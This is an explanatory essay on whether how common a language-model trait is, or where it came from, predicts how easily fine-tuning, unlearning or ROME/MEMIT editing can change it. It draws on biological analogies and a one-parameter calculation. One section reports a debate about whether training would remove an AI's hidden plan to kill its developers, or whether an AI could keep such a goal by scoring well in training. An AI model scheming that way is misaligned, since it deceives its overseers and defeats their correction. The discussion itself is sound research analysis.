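# Does a trait's prevalence or its origin in training predict how easily fine-tuning or editing can change it?

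## The question and how ease of change is measured

As a large language model learns to predict text, it also learns facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Kendare Blake wrote *Girl of Nightmares*". In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) counted how often the two names in each fact occur within 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each other in Dolma, the text used to train the open model OLMo-7B. France and Paris occurred together 18,399,078 times, and the novel and its author 112 times. If a developer wanted the model to give a different answer about one of these facts, or no answer at all, most people would guess that the fact about Paris would be harder to change or remove.

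Krishnan and colleagues found frequent facts harder to remove, but they compared facts of the same kind, famous capitals with obscure ones and famous books with obscure ones. The pair above is only an illustration, because a capital and an author differ in more than frequency (many other facts about France involve Paris).

The question is whether we can predict how hard a trait is to change from how common it is and how it arose. A trait here means any stable feature of a model's output, whether a fact it states, a behaviour, a bias or a disposition.

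### Where traits come from

A language model is first pretrained on a huge text collection, where it repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that would have reduced the error. The model becomes likely to predict "Paris" after "the capital of France is" through a very large number of these small adjustments, not because anyone entered the fact directly.

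Post-training starts from the pretrained model and usually uses three methods, described in *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example conversations that show the format and style the developer wants. Preference training raises the likelihood of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. "Fine-tuning" on its own means any further gradient training of a trained model on a smaller dataset.

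Some traits can be changed with far less computation than pretraining takes. For the largest models of OpenAI's GPT-3 generation, *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation for pretraining, 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.) Post-training therefore used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining, yet human raters preferred even a small post-trained model to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

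A more recent pipeline looks less lopsided between pretraining and post-training, at least when measured in time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected code, mathematics and question-answering data, a stage for long documents, and finally post-training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, everything before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, though those nine include repeated runs to tune the settings.

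### Unlearning and model editing

Unlearning is training meant to remove specified knowledge or behaviour while keeping the rest. The usual recipe, as Krishnan and colleagues set it out, adds two losses together (a loss is the number that training tries to make small):

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss is computed on the answers the model should unlearn. The retain loss is computed on other material the model should still predict well, and α sets its weight. Developers can choose among several forget losses. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that each step makes the target answer less likely. SimNPO is adapted from preference training but uses a rejected answer without a preferred one. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know".

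Model editing is a targeted change to a model, usually to selected weights, meant to alter one fact or association. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with unlearning. An edited model should give a specified new answer to the target questions, while an unlearned model should give anything except the old answer. Both should keep their old answers to everything else, and an unlearned model would ideally match one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. The paper then treats unlearning as a kind of editing in which the new answer is a refusal. These criteria all concern outputs, so a model can meet them while still holding the old knowledge somewhere in its weights.

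One of the classic editing methods is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced. Each layer of the network contains a block that they treat as a key-value store. A pattern of activity that stands for a subject goes in as the key *k*, and a pattern that carries what the model has learned about the subject comes out as the value *v*. If *W* is the block's output matrix, then *Wk* ≈ *v* for every stored pair. Their example moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, in three steps:

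1. Run short texts ending in "Space Needle" through the network and average the activity at the chosen layer. This gives the key, *k*\*.
2. Search for a value, *v*\*, that makes the model name Paris as the city when it replaces the layer's normal output. The search also penalises any drift in what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject stays the same sort of thing.
3. Change the matrix once, to

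$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

Here *C* summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, and Λ is proportional to the difference between *v*\* and the layer's previous output for *k*\*. The update makes the layer return exactly *v*\* for *k*\* while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to thousands of new pairs at once. Its method, MEMIT, solves for them together and spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model) instead of changing only one.

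### What "common" and "designed" can mean

"Common" can refer to three quantities, and "prevalence" covers them all. Exposure frequency is how often the fact or behaviour appeared in the training data, which the counts for Paris and Blake measure. Behaviour rate is the share of relevant prompts on which one model shows the trait. Spread across models is the share of models that show it.

A trait's exposure frequency, behaviour rate and spread across models can easily differ. A model whose training data contains Blake's name beside her book only 112 times may still name her every time anyone asks, so a low exposure frequency can accompany a behaviour rate of 100%. Spread and behaviour rate can also differ, as with hallucination in the narrow sense of adding information that a supplied text does not contain. Türkoğlu reports rates of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT, its post-trained successor.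 Both models have the trait, so its spread across the pair is total, but the behaviour rate roughly halved.

Behaviour rate also depends on which prompts one counts. OpenAI's models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors with GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

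The goblins also illustrate one kind of origin, in which a model learns a trait that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to the training of the Nerdy personality, where the company had unknowingly given creature metaphors especially high rewards. Developers train in other traits on purpose. For example, Olmo 3 Instruct gives short answers because Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths of answers in their preference data to encourage concision. A few traits are edited in by hand, such as the false claim that the Space Needle is in Paris.

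ROME's edits are only partly made "by hand". A person picks the new fact, but ROME finds the value *v*\* by numerical optimisation, so no person chooses the numbers that go into the matrix. Humans do write prompts, which are outside the weights. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's developer prompt to curb the goblins. Such an instruction can change what the model says without changing anything it has learned.

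"Designed" is an awkward category for a neural network. A developer who wants brevity chooses examples and scores, but gradient descent sets the weights. The update rule has no term for the developer's intent, so the same kind of arithmetic produces both intended and unintended traits. For example, OpenAI's training for the Nerdy personality produced an unwanted goblin tic along with the style the company wanted.

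So if origin predicts difficulty, it must do so through something that tends to accompany intention. Candidates include the amount of training data and the point in training at which the model learned the trait. Unintended traits tend to come from pretraining and intended ones from post-training, but there are exceptions. The goblins were unintended and came from post-training, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining.

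### Four measurements of ease

The most obvious measure of how easily a trait changes is the number of examples, update steps or units of computation needed before the old answer stops appearing. One can also fix the amount of training and record how far the old answer has declined by the end. Either measure means little unless the training settings match. When Krishnan and colleagues tuned their unlearning runs on OLMo-7B, the model collapsed more often than it forgot effectively, and a collapsed model will look as if its facts were easy to remove.

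A change may also hold only for the wording that produced it. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) used ROME to edit facts in Meta's Llama-2-7B chat model. The model gave the new answer 99.9% of the time on the benchmark's direct prompts, but 74.7% of the time when the prompts were paraphrased and 16.9% when they cast doubt on the new fact. The researchers also had GPT-4 play a user and chat around the subject of 50 facts that MEMIT had successfully edited. The model went back to the original answer in 38% of those conversations.

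Damage to a model's other abilities has to be measured separately. If a model has been edited to say that Michael Jordan plays baseball, Meng and colleagues suggest asking it what Kobe Bryant plays and checking whether its text degenerates into "baseball baseball baseball". In their test with 10,000 edits, GPT-J got 27.0% of unrelated facts right before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT, and 0.9% after ROME, which made the same edits one at a time. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that when MEMIT also edited one fact at a time, accuracy on neighbouring facts declined continuously as the edits accumulated.

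Unlearning can fail in the same way. When Li and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Llama-2-7B, the overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers dropped to zero on both the facts it was supposed to forget and the facts it was supposed to keep. The method would get a perfect score if judged only on forgetting. The choice of test also matters. In one of Krishnan and colleagues' experiments on invented biographies, the model's ability to answer questions about people outside the unlearning set fell by 25%, but its ability to complete their biographies fell by only 10%.

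The last measure is relapse, when a trait that a developer has corrected returns after further training for some other reason. To measure it, one fine-tunes the changed model on material unrelated to the trait and then repeats the original test. This matters because developers often train a model in several rounds. According to OpenAI's account of the goblins, which Gizmodo quotes, later training can also spread or reinforce a rewarded quirk, especially when the model's own outputs go back into the training data.

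There is no reason to expect the four measurements to agree. In an example with invented numbers, a model signs off letters with "Best regards", where its developer would prefer "Kind regards", and gives the wrong birth year for a minor poet. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy for each trait until the new output appears on 95 of 100 test prompts, and then tries 100 prompts of other kinds.

| | Sign-off | Poet's birth year |
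|---|---|---|
| Training examples needed | 40 | 200 |
| Old output returns, out of 100 reworded prompts | 45 | 5 |

The sign-off changes quickly because the model gave "Best regards" only a slightly higher probability than the alternatives. But many kinds of request call for a sign-off, and the fine-tuning examples covered only a few, so the old one returns in a complaint to a landlord or a note in French. The poet's birth year takes longer to change because the training data contained no other year for this poet. Once changed, it mostly stays changed, since few kinds of question involve it.

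The choice of measure can reverse the apparent effect of prevalence. The sign-off is far more common in the training data than the poet. Studying the same model, a researcher who measured ease of change by counting training examples would conclude that the more common trait is easier to change, while one who measured it by rewording the prompts would conclude that it is harder.

### The two hypotheses

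The first hypothesis is that more common traits are harder to change. Prevalence has three senses and ease of change has four measurements, so the hypothesis has twelve versions, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

The second idea is that traits that arose in training are harder to change than designed ones. It borrows from an argument about evolved organisms. Since gradient descent produces nearly everything in a trained model, testing this means comparing traits that nobody intended with traits that developers trained in on purpose or wrote in by hand.

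The two hypotheses are also easy to confuse, because a trait that a model picked up from pretraining text without anyone intending it may also have appeared in that text millions of times. If the trait proves hard to change, either hypothesis could explain why. Telling them apart requires a comparison that varies origin while holding exposure frequency fixed, or the reverse.

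## The argument that evolved traits resist modification

The idea that trained traits are harder to change than designed ones comes from biology, where some features have barely changed in hundreds of millions of years. Vertebrates differ widely in size, diet and habitat, yet every vertebrate embryo forms a notochord, the rod around which the backbone develops. One explanation is that much of the body that develops later depends on early features like this one, so almost any change to them does harm. If training builds neural networks in a similar way, with later features depending on earlier ones, the traits a model learns in training might be hard to change for the same reason.

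In five steps, the argument goes:

1. Natural selection builds organisms bit by bit, so later traits come to depend on earlier ones.
2. A trait on which many others depend resists change.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in this respect, so traits that arise in training also gather dependents.
4. Designed traits gather few dependents or none.
5. Therefore traits that arose in training resist modification, and designed traits don't.

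This argument is a reconstruction from two literatures that mostly address other questions. The biologists wanted to explain why some parts of development change so little over evolutionary time, and most of the people who compare AI training with evolution are arguing about whether developers can give an AI the goals they intend. The conclusion also requires an easily overlooked step, that designed traits gather fewer dependents than trained ones. If they gather just as many, knowing a trait's origin doesn't help predict how hard it is to change.

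### Generative entrenchment

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, calls this kind of dependence "generative entrenchment". In *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, Wimsatt and Schank (2004) define it using a diagram whose points stand for parts, processes or events in a developing organism, with arrows from each point to whatever it affects. A point's entrenchment is how much of the organism one can reach from it by following the arrows. In one of their gene networks, losing the connection from gene 16 to gene 13 should disrupt far more than losing the connection from gene 5 to gene 3, because the first leads on to genes 19, 14, 17, 5 and 3, with other branches along the way, while the second ends at gene 3.

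In the simplest models, the chance that a modification is an improvement falls exponentially with the number of things that depend on the modified part. As a hypothetical example, suppose that after a random change to a gene, each of its dependents has a 90% chance of still working, independently of the others. The chance that all of them still work is 59% with 5 dependents and about 0.5% with 50.

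Wimsatt and Schank also ran simulations, adapted from earlier ones by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. Kauffman had started with 100 copies of an ideal network of 20 genes and 20 connections, let random mutations rewire them, and gave more offspring to the networks that stayed closest to the ideal, counting every connection equally. After 1,000 generations, mutation had replaced about 45% of the original connections, apparently at random. Wimsatt and Schank changed one assumption, so that losing a connection reduced fitness more if more genes lay downstream of it. Their networks also lost about half of the original connections, but almost all the losses were among connections with few genes downstream.

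The simulations assume that changing an entrenched part does more harm, so they can't be evidence for it. They do show that the difference in harm needn't be large, since some connections survived much better than others even when selection favoured them only slightly more.

There are exceptions, some of which Wimsatt and Schank say they can't yet explain. Amphibians, sea squirts and sea urchins vary a good deal in early development, although on the simplest version of the argument the earliest stages should vary least between species, since everything else comes after them. Some biologists describe an hourglass pattern, in which embryos of related species differ at first, converge in the middle of development and then diverge again. Duplicated genes, backup mechanisms and division into modules should all reduce entrenchment, because less then depends on any one part. A neural network may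 have plenty of such redundancy. That would make it safer to alter any one part, but it could also make a trait harder to remove, since a developer would have to find every copy of whatever produces it.

A more basic problem is that entrenched genes resist change because of selection, not because they are especially hard to alter. A mutation can hit one as easily as any other gene, but the organisms that carry the mutation tend to die or leave fewer offspring, so the change doesn't last.

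Fine-tuning has no such filter unless the developer adds one. Suppose a model uses what it knows about Paris to answer questions about the French parliament, the Metro and the 2024 Olympics, and a developer trains it to say that the capital of France is Lyon. If the training data contains nothing else, training will change the weights until the model says "Lyon", regardless of how its other answers change. If the developer also includes a retain loss to preserve those other answers, the two objectives can conflict, and the change may take longer or remain incomplete.

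Depending on how the developer trains a neural network, an entrenched trait could be hard to change, or changing it could damage the network's other behavior. A researcher who counted only the training steps needed to install "Lyon" might miss that damage and conclude that a heavily entrenched fact was easy to change.

### Canalization

Biologists have a second idea that sounds similar, called canalization. A trait is canalized if development produces it reliably despite disturbances from the environment or from other genes. The developmental biologist Conrad Waddington, who introduced the term, pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys, where the ball's path is the course a trait takes as it develops. If the valley is deep, it takes a lot of shaking to knock the ball into a different one.

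Entrenchment describes what depends on a trait, while canalization describes how reliably the trait appears. A highly canalized trait can still be easy to change. Human head hair, for example, grows under almost any diet, climate or upbringing, yet a barber can remove it in ten minutes, although it grows back.

The nearest equivalent in AI is a trait that appears regardless of the random starting weights, the order of the data or the developer's choice of settings. Such a trait would be common across models. We could infer that it is hard to prevent by varying those conditions, but not that it is hard to remove afterwards by fine-tuning.

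Some philosophers have tried to define "innate" as "canalized". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reports Stefan Linquist's objection that the landscape describes the reliability of development without explaining it. We know that a valley is deep only because the ball stays in it. Similarly, saying that a model's habit resists change because it sits in a deep valley only restates that the habit resists change.

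Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery object that there is no single scale of canalization, because which of two traits is more canalized can depend on which influence is considered. A male cowbird's song depends little on the songs of other males, whereas a song sparrow's depends on them heavily. But the cowbird's song also develops in response to how females react to it, and it is more sensitive to this influence than the songs of most sparrows are.

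They add that the influences are often surprising. For example, how much a mother rat licks her male pups affects their sexual performance as adults. If nobody thinks to test the factor that matters, a trait will look fixed when it isn't. Similarly, a trait that has survived every kind of fine-tuning tried so far may still change under a kind nobody has tried.

### Why selection can't change what everyone shares

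There is one sense in which universal traits really do resist selection, and the mathematics is short. Plant and animal breeders use a formula called the breeder's equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

*S* is the difference between the average of the parents the breeder picks and that of the whole population. *h*², the heritability, is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on. *R* is how far the average moves in one generation. If the maize in a field averages 200 cm tall, the breeder picks parents that average 220 cm, and the heritability is 0.4, the next generation should average 208 cm.

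The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a trait that doesn't vary, humans having one head. Any parents one picks have the same number of heads as everybody else, so *S* is zero, and therefore *R* is too. Heritability is undefined because there is no variation to divide into genetic and environmental shares.

The rule for a single gene says the same thing in more detail. In the simplest case each individual carries one of two variants, and those with the favoured variant leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as the rest. If the favoured variant has frequency *q*, then in one generation it changes by

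$$\Delta q = \frac{s\,q(1-q)}{1+sq} \approx s\,q(1-q)$$

where the approximation holds for small *s*. The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is largest when the population is evenly mixed and zero when everyone is the same. With an advantage of 10% (*s* = 0.1), the favoured variant gains about 2.5 percentage points in a generation when half the population has it. It gains only about 0.1 points when 1% or 99% have it, and nothing when nobody has it.

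The closer a trait is to universal, the longer selection takes to displace it. Each generation multiplies the odds of the favoured variant, *q*/(1 − *q*), by 1 + *s*. With *s* = 0.1, a variant that starts in one individual in 100 reaches half the population in about 48 generations. A variant that starts in one in a million takes about 145, ignoring the bad luck that often wipes out very rare variants. It starts ten thousand times rarer but takes only three times as long. If no individual carries the variant, selection alone cannot spread it.

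Selection can only sort among variants that already exist, so it can't change a trait that is uniform in a population until a new mutation introduces variation. This limit is specific to selection, so it doesn't show that common traits are harder to change by other means. Surgery and drugs, for example, don't need variation to change a trait.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't need existing variation either, because the developer supplies the new answer in the training examples. Reinforcement learning is more like selection, since it can only reward answers that the model happens to produce, and the equations for the two are closely related. Even in reinforcement learning, a trait is "universal" in the relevant sense only if a single model shows it all or nearly all of the time. It makes no difference whether every other model also has the trait.

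### Universal, evolved and fixed

People readily infer that a trait can't be changed because everyone has it or because it evolved. Griffiths, Machery and Linquist proposed that the everyday idea of innateness conflates three features: being typical of the species, serving some purpose, and developing the same way whatever the environment, which they call fixity.

They tested this with short descriptions of birdsong that varied the three features independently, and asked people without relevant training whether the song was innate. People said yes when the song was fixed, even if it was neither typical nor useful. Typicality by itself also made people more likely to say yes, and so did purpose, though less strongly. In a later study, asking whether the song was "in the DNA" produced the same pattern.

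Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels expected scientists to answer more carefully, but the scientists answered much as everyone else did. The samples of scientists were small, and birdsong is a narrow test. People became more systematic when they saw how the descriptions differed and had to justify their answers.

In 1919, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Knight Dunlap complained about a writer who posited a "pugnacious instinct" and concluded that war would always be necessary. Someone who says that language models will always hallucinate because all of them do now makes a similar mistake. InstructGPT, which was fine-tuned from GPT-3, still hallucinated, but only about half as often.

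A trait can have some of the three features without the others. Nearly all humans acquire a typical set of gut bacteria, which philosophers cite as a trait that is universal but not innate. It isn't fixed either, since a strong course of antibiotics can change it. Almost everyone also believes that water quenches thirst, presumably because they have learned it from drinking water.

Phenylketonuria shows that an inherited condition can be very sensitive to its environment. People with it have two faulty copies of a gene for an enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, a component of most dietary protein. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up in the blood and causes severe intellectual disability. Hospitals now screen newborns for it, and a diet low in phenylalanine, started early, prevents most of the harm. Until doctors tried the diet, the disability would have looked as fixed as any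 trait could. Philip Kitcher makes the general point that a genetic disease might develop in every environment except the ones clinicians set up to treat it. But phenylketonuria is rare, and nobody thinks selection favoured the disability, so the case is not evidence about traits that are common or useful.

Appetite is a better test, as it is universal and has an obvious evolutionary purpose. Semaglutide, a drug that mimics a gut hormone involved in feeling full, reduces appetite substantially, but people who stop taking it usually regain much of the weight they lost. The drug suppresses appetite without removing whatever produces it, so whether appetite counts as easy to change depends on whether "change" means suppressing it or removing its cause.

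The Russian fox experiment went further and changed what the animals inherited. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes, letting only the tamest in each generation reproduce. Within about six generations, some pups whimpered for human attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. Foxes' fear of people presumably evolved long ago, yet selection reduced it quickly. Belyaev's foxes had an advantage over a typical wild population, because they came from fur farms where foxes had lived alongside humans for decades. They also varied in how fearful they were, which the breeder's equation requires for selection to change a trait.

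People chose these counterexamples because they are striking. They prove that evolved or universal traits are sometimes easy to change, but they don't show how often. Prevalence or origin might still predict difficulty fairly well on average. Philosophers disagree about this even for biological traits. Nicholas Shea argues that the properties people associate with innateness don't cluster together, while Muhammad Ali Khalidi argues that they do, at least in psychology. For AI models, the only way to find out is to compare many traits.

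### Does gradient descent resemble natural selection?

The best-known comparison between evolution and AI training comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably wipe out humanity. They describe AIs as "grown" rather than "crafted". Engineers write and understand the code that runs the training, but that code then adjusts billions or trillions of numbers that nobody understands. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page in the book's online supplement, argues that engineers therefore have "far less ability to shape" how such an AI will behave. When they train an AI for a new ability, they get whatever mostly working solution the optimiser finds, rather than one they chose.

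That claim is about precision. It doesn't follow that a grown trait will resist later change, and that isn't stated on the page. A trained model's behaviour could change readily but rarely in exactly the way the developer wanted. The goblins in OpenAI's models are an example of imprecise shaping, but that doesn't show how hard they were to remove.

Yudkowsky similarly uses evolution to argue about what training produces. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, an essay by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, Yudkowsky reasons that selection optimised humans for passing on their genes but humans ended up caring about other things, so gradient descent alone won't give an AI the values its developers aim for. If he is right, training may produce values other than the intended ones, but those values could still be easy to change afterwards.

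In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) thinks the analogy fails even for its intended purpose. That purpose is to support the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of safety methods, as human abilities leapt ahead of what evolution had slowly built. He points out that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, whereas evolution makes one. For most of history, nearly all of that learning died with the individual. Progress sped up enormously once culture let people pass some of it on. AI developers don't train a new learner from scratch for a billion steps, delete it, and take one step with a slower outer process, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same kind of leap.

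Pope says we should find the mechanism that produced an outcome in evolution and then check whether AI training has it too. If it doesn't, he thinks the evolutionary example shouldn't change our forecasts at all. His argument isn't about how changeable traits are, but his method applies to that question.

Evolved traits become entrenched because new traits build on old ones, and because random changes to the old ones usually break something. The first condition plausibly holds for neural networks too. Gradient descent also makes small improvements to whatever is already there, and a network that has learned to recognise words can use that ability when it learns grammar.

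The second part of the argument doesn't carry over well to training. A mutation changes a gene regardless of what the gene does, whereas a training step adjusts all the weights together, using an estimate of how each one affects the loss. A single step can therefore change one part of the network along with the parts that rely on it, provided the training data tests those parts. The calculation with 50 dependents, in which a random change left everything working about 0.5% of the time, assumed that nothing would adjust to the change.

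*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* accepts that natural selection and gradient descent can both produce values that are useful for a while and later turn out to be misaligned. But it argues that they do so through importantly different mechanisms, which limit the kinds of misalignment each could produce. A similar view seems right for resistance to change. Both processes may make some traits depend on others, but gradient descent is much better at changing the traits that others depend on.

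Selective breeding resembles AI training more closely than natural selection does. A breeder decides which animals reproduce and what surroundings they grow up in, much as a developer chooses the training data and what to reward. Dogs descend from wolves, but many breeds rarely attack people unprompted. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that selection can be more or less Darwinian, and that the more it is guided by intelligent agents with foresight, the less reason there is to expect the results of selection in the wild. They suggest that the development of AI may be more like domestication.

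The breeding comparison mostly counts against the claim that evolved traits resist modification. Breeders have changed old and useful traits, such as fear of humans, within a few generations. They must wait for a suitable variant to appear and can only choose between whole animals, whereas a developer can write the answer she wants and compute how to move each weight towards it. But selecting for one trait often brings others with it, and some dog breeds have serious health problems as a result. We'd expect such side effects if traits are connected, so breeding is no evidence that changing one trait will leave the others as they were.

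### Designed traits gather dependents too

A trait's entrenchment is defined by how much depends on it, regardless of where the trait came from. Wimsatt and Schank even include regular features of the environment, such as the cycle of the seasons, among the things on which development comes to depend.

People often make design choices that become hard to change once other things are built on them. In the early decades of computing, programmers deliberately stored years as two digits to save memory. This was often easy to alter in any one program, but by the 1990s so many programs, files and forms relied on it that companies and governments spent years preparing for the year 2000, at a cost commonly estimated in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

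A similar thing could happen in a language model. Developers choose arbitrary markers to separate a user's message from the model's reply, and they teach this format early in post-training. Later stages of training all use it. Even though people designed the format, a developer who wanted to change the markers at the end might have to check everything the model had learned since. By contrast, a model may have picked up an obscure poet's wrong birth year from a web page without anyone intending it, and little else in the model is likely to depend on that error.

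If entrenchment matters in neural networks, that is a reason to examine when a model learned a trait and what it has since learned that depends on it. Traits learned early in pretraining have had the most time for other traits to build on them. This could make unintended traits harder to change on average, but it wouldn't help predict how hard it is to change an unintended trait learned in the last stage of training.

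### Whatever gradient descent put in, it can take out

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the way AIs are made. They argue that if gradient descent produced a trait by adjusting weights, it can remove the trait by adjusting them again. Pope and Nora Belrose make a similar claim in *AI is easy to control*, using the example of an AI that is secretly planning to kill its developers. As quoted in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, they say gradient descent will make such plotting less likely because the circuitry behind it can be "dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance".

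*Some quick thoughts*, whose author expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, replies that training may leave such a plan alone. An AI that wants something unrelated to human welfare, and understands that for now it has to score well in training, will score well. Training adjusts the weights according to how they affect the score, so it does not favor replacing this goal with another that would have led to the same answers. Pope and Belrose would presumably reply that the scheming takes up capacity the network could put to better use, so removing it would improve the score a little. Which of them is right depends on how much a hidden plan reduces performance, and neither the quotation nor the reply to it includes a measurement of that.

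The same reply, *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, also argues that as a network develops more general abilities, there is no reason for gradient descent to preserve the goals of the algorithms it implemented earlier, since a new algorithm could score just as well with different goals. On this view, even good values would be easy to lose. The author is pessimistic about controlling AI, but that pessimism doesn't depend on trained traits being hard to change.

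The slogan is more plausible for ordinary traits. If a model keeps mentioning goblins, a developer can collect prompts that elicit these mentions and train on better answers. The weights that produce the mentions affect the loss on those prompts, so training will change them. But the developer has to know about the trait and find prompts that elicit it. A bad habit that appears only in long Welsh conversations, for example, could survive a lot of training on short English ones. It might also disappear by accident, because the same weights affect many behaviors.

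"Take out" is also a stronger claim than "change". Training on better answers rewards the model for not mentioning goblins, but the model could learn when to hold back while keeping the underlying tendency. The argument from gradient descent doesn't establish whether training removes a trait or only suppresses it.

A developer also can't run the training backwards. Each step of pretraining depended on the weights at that moment, and gradient ascent doesn't retrace those steps. It makes the unwanted answer less likely without specifying what should replace it, and it has no natural stopping point because the answer's probability can always fall further. That may be why Li and colleagues' model also lost the facts it was meant to keep.

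Critics of *AI is easy to control* have mostly raised other objections. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* grants that having an AI's weights is a reason for hope, but says that there is a "huge gap" between having them and understanding what goes on inside, and that research into the inner workings of AIs is slow. *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* argues that even with an easy technical solution, competition and coordination problems would still be good reasons to worry about an AI takeover. Both objections could be right even if developers can quickly train away any trait they can identify.

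## What the mathematics of training predicts

Gradient descent can change any trait that affects the loss, but how long it takes to change a common trait depends heavily on the training method. Even a model with a single adjustable number shows why.

### A model with one parameter

Take again the model that signs off letters with "Best regards" where its developer would prefer "Kind regards". It writes the new sign-off with probability *q* and the old one with probability 1 − *q*, so 1 − *q* is the behaviour rate of the old habit. The model's only parameter is the log-odds of the new sign-off:

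$$\theta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

While the old habit dominates, θ is negative, and −θ is the confidence margin, the log-odds that the model gives its current answer. A model that writes "Best regards" 90% of the time has a margin of 2.2, and at 99.9% the margin is 6.9. This example is made up for illustration and is not a published result, though the calculus is standard.

A small change in θ changes *q* by *q*(1 − *q*) times as much. Each training method pushes a different quantity uphill, and the chain rule gives the size of the push on θ:

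- Fine-tuning on the new answer raises ln *q*. The update is (1/*q*) × *q*(1 − *q*) = 1 − *q*.
- Gradient ascent raises the loss on the old answer, −ln(1 − *q*). The update is *q*.
- Reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for the new answer and 0 for the old one raises the average reward, which is *q*. The update is *q*(1 − *q*).

To find the time each method needs, divide each small change in θ by the update and add up the results between the starting point and θ = 0, where the two sign-offs are equally likely. The answer depends only on *R*, the starting odds of the old answer against the new one. *R* is 9 when *q* starts at 0.1 and 999 when it starts at 0.001. With a step size of one, and treating training as continuous, the times to reach *q* = 0.5 are:

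| Method | Update | Time | From *q* = 0.1 | From *q* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new answer | 1 − *q* | ln *R* + 1 − 1/*R* | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| Gradient ascent on the old answer | *q* | *R* + ln *R* − 1 | 10.2 | 1,005 |
| Reinforcement learning | *q*(1 − *q*) | *R* + 2 ln *R* − 1/*R* | 13.3 | 1,013 |

The units are arbitrary because smaller steps take proportionally longer, so the ratios are more informative. When the new answer is a hundred times rarer, fine-tuning takes about 2.6 times as long, reinforcement learning 76 times and gradient ascent 99 times. The time for fine-tuning is roughly the confidence margin plus one, while the time for the other two grows exponentially with the margin.

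Fine-tuning works well even when the new answer starts out unlikely, because the developer supplies that answer. When the model gives "Kind regards" a probability of 0.001, its error on an example containing those words is almost total, so each such example moves it by nearly a full step. Someone who only read the letters might still think at first that the training wasn't working, because 4.8 of the 7.9 units go toward raising the new sign-off from 0.1% of letters to 10%.

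The stronger habit takes 4.8 more units of training time to change, whatever target the developer sets. If she wants "Kind regards" in 95% of letters, fine-tuning takes 24.0 units from *q* = 0.1 and 28.9 from *q* = 0.001. At this target, the final part of training takes most of the time, because the updates shrink as the model gets the answer right, so the starting value of *q* makes little difference to the total.

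Gradient ascent never needs the model to write "Kind regards", but it is slow for a different reason. When the old answer has a probability of 99.9%, that probability barely responds to a change in θ, so each update is tiny. In this mathematical model, gradient ascent exactly reverses ordinary training. Moving from even odds to 99.9% would take 1,005 units of training on "Best regards", and moving back takes 1,005 units of gradient ascent. About 900 of those units are spent raising the new answer's probability from 0.1% to 1%. The updates then grow, and they stay near full size once the old answer's probability is close to zero.

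A near-universal behaviour therefore changes slowly under a method that has to wait for the model to produce the alternative, and much faster under one that supplies it. This suggests that the unlearning method should affect how much a behaviour's frequency influences how hard it is to unlearn. Refusal training supplies a new answer, so it should behave more like the method in the first row of the table than the one in the second.

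### Reinforcement learning and selection

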